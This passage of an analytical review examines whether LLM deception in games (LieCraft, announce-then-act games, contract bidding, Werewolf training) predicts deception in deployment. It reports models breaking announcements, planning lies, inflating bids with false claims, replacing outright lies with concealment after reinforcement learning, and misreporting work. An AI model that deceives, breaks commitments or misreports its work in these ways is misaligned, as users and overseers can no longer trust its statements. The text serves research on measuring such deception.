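| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 77% | 71% | 80% |

Qwen2.5 defected far more often than Gemma 3 27B in the fantasy theme, but the reverse happened in the financial crisis theme. Across all 12 models, defection in the fantasy theme correlates at about 0.4 with average defection in the eight serious themes. (This leaves out a theme about criminals, in which defecting means helping undercover police.) Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which defected almost everywhere, the correlation is about −0.2. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so there is little reason to trust the fantasy results as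 a forecast of defection in the serious themes, even when the rules are identical.

Realistic settings didn't consistently make models behave better, either. The average defection rate was 40% in the fantasy theme, 46% in the financial crisis and 14% in insurance.

Models that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the time when it chose that role. But if it played each theme equally often, about nine in ten of its defections came from the fantasy and criminal themes, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would deceive anyone in a hospital or a bank. Olson and colleagues also tested models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at achieving their goals, so a model can become more willing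 to deceive while becoming less skilled at it.

### Was the lie already in the plan?

Another way to let a model choose whether to deceive is to have it announce an action and then act in private. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models broke between 29.4% (Qwen3-30B) and 68.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) of their announcements in the one-shot promise games described earlier, but the experimenters had written those announcements.

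In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents played six kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then chose an action. A lie counted as premeditated if the agent planned one action, announced another and then didn't take the announced action.

Rates depended heavily on the game. Llama 4 Maverick broke 10.2% of its announcements in a game about sharing a fishery and 98.6% in one about avoiding a crowded bar. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%. (The paper's summary gives one model a range of 0% to 98.6%, but those two figures belong to Claude and Llama.)

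In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned more than 90% of their lies. The exception was GPT-5.2, which had planned only 4.5% in a game where one player must volunteer to give up some payoff for the group. A planned lie is better evidence of intention than a false claim alone, but the prompt probably raised the share of lies that were planned. It had each agent state both what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ, and it showed the agent its plan again before the final choice. The one-shot prompt required only an action and a brief reason, which may be why it revealed so little awareness of deception.

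A player that doesn't do what it announced can also help the other players. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although everyone does better if all order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and each diner earned 2.00. Llama usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and each diner earned 2.99. Both models ordered a different dish from the one they announced at least 96% of the time, but only GPT-5.2 harmed the other diners by doing so.

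A one-round test would also have predicted the next nine rounds poorly. In the same game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2 became less reliable in the volunteering game, where the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to more than 33%. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dining game together, both soon stopped announcing the cheap dish but kept ordering the expensive one, so their announcements became honest without any change in how they treated each other.

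### Does more lying bring more wins?

Competition outside games might also encourage agents to lie if lying helped them win. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated bids for 50 contracts, ranging from technology consulting to retail. Each bidder knew its own true abilities and costs. GPT-4o played the client, and a second copy of GPT-4o checked the bids for false claims.

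In one study, when six models each submitted a single bid, explicit permission to deceive raised the share of bids with at least one false claim from 88% to 94%. The study's measure of how much of a bid was deceptive rose from 0.48 to 0.67. The win rate changed little, from 5.7% to 6.7%. With about 300 bids in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, so permission could still have a small benefit. In longer contests between two models, the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and the same in the seventh.

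The models then reviewed one session and rewrote their own instructions. Even without permission to deceive, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and their bids became more deceptive. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception. The models clearly lied more, but that may not be why they won more often, since they could also have learned what the client wanted or how their rival argued.

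A comparison with honest agents would help separate these explanations, but the study's "honesty-guided" agents were not honest. Gemini won every bid under that guidance, but it and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

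They also found that deceptive strategies worked better on new contracts. Qwen won all nine after deception-guided revision and about six after honesty-guided revision. If Qwen tried each contract once after each kind of revision, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

### What if the model thinks it is only a game?

Game designers use the term "magic circle" for the space in which players suspend ordinary rules of conduct. A model that recognises a game may behave differently in it than elsewhere. Olson and colleagues wrote new rules and realistic themes to reduce this problem. But players in the hospital theme still collect points, choose secret roles and vote on whom to accuse, so a model could still easily recognise it as a game.

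*Four Bridges* argues that its results should matter outside the game because it gives agents goals and private information without telling them to deceive, as many real tasks do. It also suggests that models acquire a tendency to deceive in training, which would make the tendency unlikely to be specific to one game. This is plausible, but the prompt instructs every agent to maximise its score and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret. An agent that says nothing about the bad room may simply be keeping a secret as instructed. This explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 5, which usually proposed the bad room to another agent.

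Models may also suspect that they are being tested for honesty and behave better than usual, so *Four Bridges* suggests that its deception rates are, if anything, too low. But it also accepts that a model may care less about the consequences of deception in a game, which would make the rates too high. Without a measurement of both effects, the direction of the error is unknown. The weak response to the warning that the room was fatal doesn't settle this, since a model might ignore the warning because it thinks the death is fictional or because it cares little about the other agents.

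### Does training on these games teach deception?

Developers also use games to train models, and a model rewarded for fooling opponents might become more deceptive in general. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate winning play in three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for winning more games.

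The model was also tested on AI-LieDar before and after training. In this test, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. The table shows the model's behavior in about 290 dialogues at each stage.

| Stage | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
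| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outright lies halved over the whole of training. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies (concealing or equivocating) replaced them, and the share of truthful answers didn't change significantly. An evaluator who checked only for false statements would wrongly conclude that learning to win had made the model more honest.

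The same change appeared in the games. Hidden players told fewer lies that the record could disprove, but the share of their speeches that accused someone they knew was innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 40%.

After 180 training steps, the model's win rate as a hidden player had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against the model it trained with, but it stayed at 37.5% against a model it had not trained with. Its gains at finding hidden players did carry over to the new opponent. In this experiment, the model's way of deceiving spread beyond the games more readily than its skill at winning by deception, though we can't infer from one small model what the same training would do to a frontier model.

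Rewards for winning may also be an inefficient way to teach these skills. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that such rewards did not reliably teach models to play social deduction games well, and that adding rewards for reading and influencing other players worked better. Evaluators might worry more about the added rewards because they directly reward influencing others.

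*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on misaligned examples in fields such as coding and medicine made them dishonest in unrelated areas. Training models on lies that a game's rules permit may not have the same effect, but Olson and colleagues considered the risk serious enough that they chose not to build a training system for LieCraft.

### What would connect a game score to deployment?

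The best evidence would come from recording a group of models' game scores before release, then measuring how often the models deceive in real use. An easier first step is to compare game scores with other tests of honesty. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 12 models that played Among Us in a 3D world and compared each model's win rate as an impostor with its score on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

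The correlation was −0.16, so more honest models won slightly less often, but this was far from significant. With 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.45. A weak link would be unsurprising, because the win rate measures a model's ability in an assigned role, while MASK measures its behavior under pressure. Win rates also depend on unrelated settings. When Ahn and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, its win rate as an impostor fell from 58% to 21%, mostly because it kept waiting for a chance to kill without witnesses.

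Defection rates from LieCraft or deception rates from *Four Bridges* would be fairer to compare with honesty at work, and suitable tests of that honesty exist. *AgentDecept* (2026) checks agents' reports against records of what they did, in 477 tasks that put them under pressure and matching tasks that do not. *DecepEval* (2026) covers 28 professional scenarios, with and without inducements to deceive. Inducements raised deception in all nine models it tested and sometimes reversed their ranking. Even results from a professional task can therefore be a poor guide to the same task under different conditions, so a game score would have to predict behaviour under several conditions.

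Estimating how often a model will deceive in use also requires multiplying its deception rate on a test by how often the tested situation occurs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this point about harmful content, and the arithmetic is the same for deception. If a model deceives in 70% of cases like *Four Bridges*, but only one conversation in 10,000 is like that, those cases would produce deception in 0.007% of conversations. If the model also misreports its work in 1% of coding tasks, and these make up a tenth of its conversations, that would add 0.1%, about 14 times as much, which a ranking based on the game would miss.

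*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares rates forecast from simulated conversations with rates in production for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. One stated expectation is that the forecasts will generally fall within a factor of two to five of the real rates. None of the game studies has checked its scores against deployment in this way.
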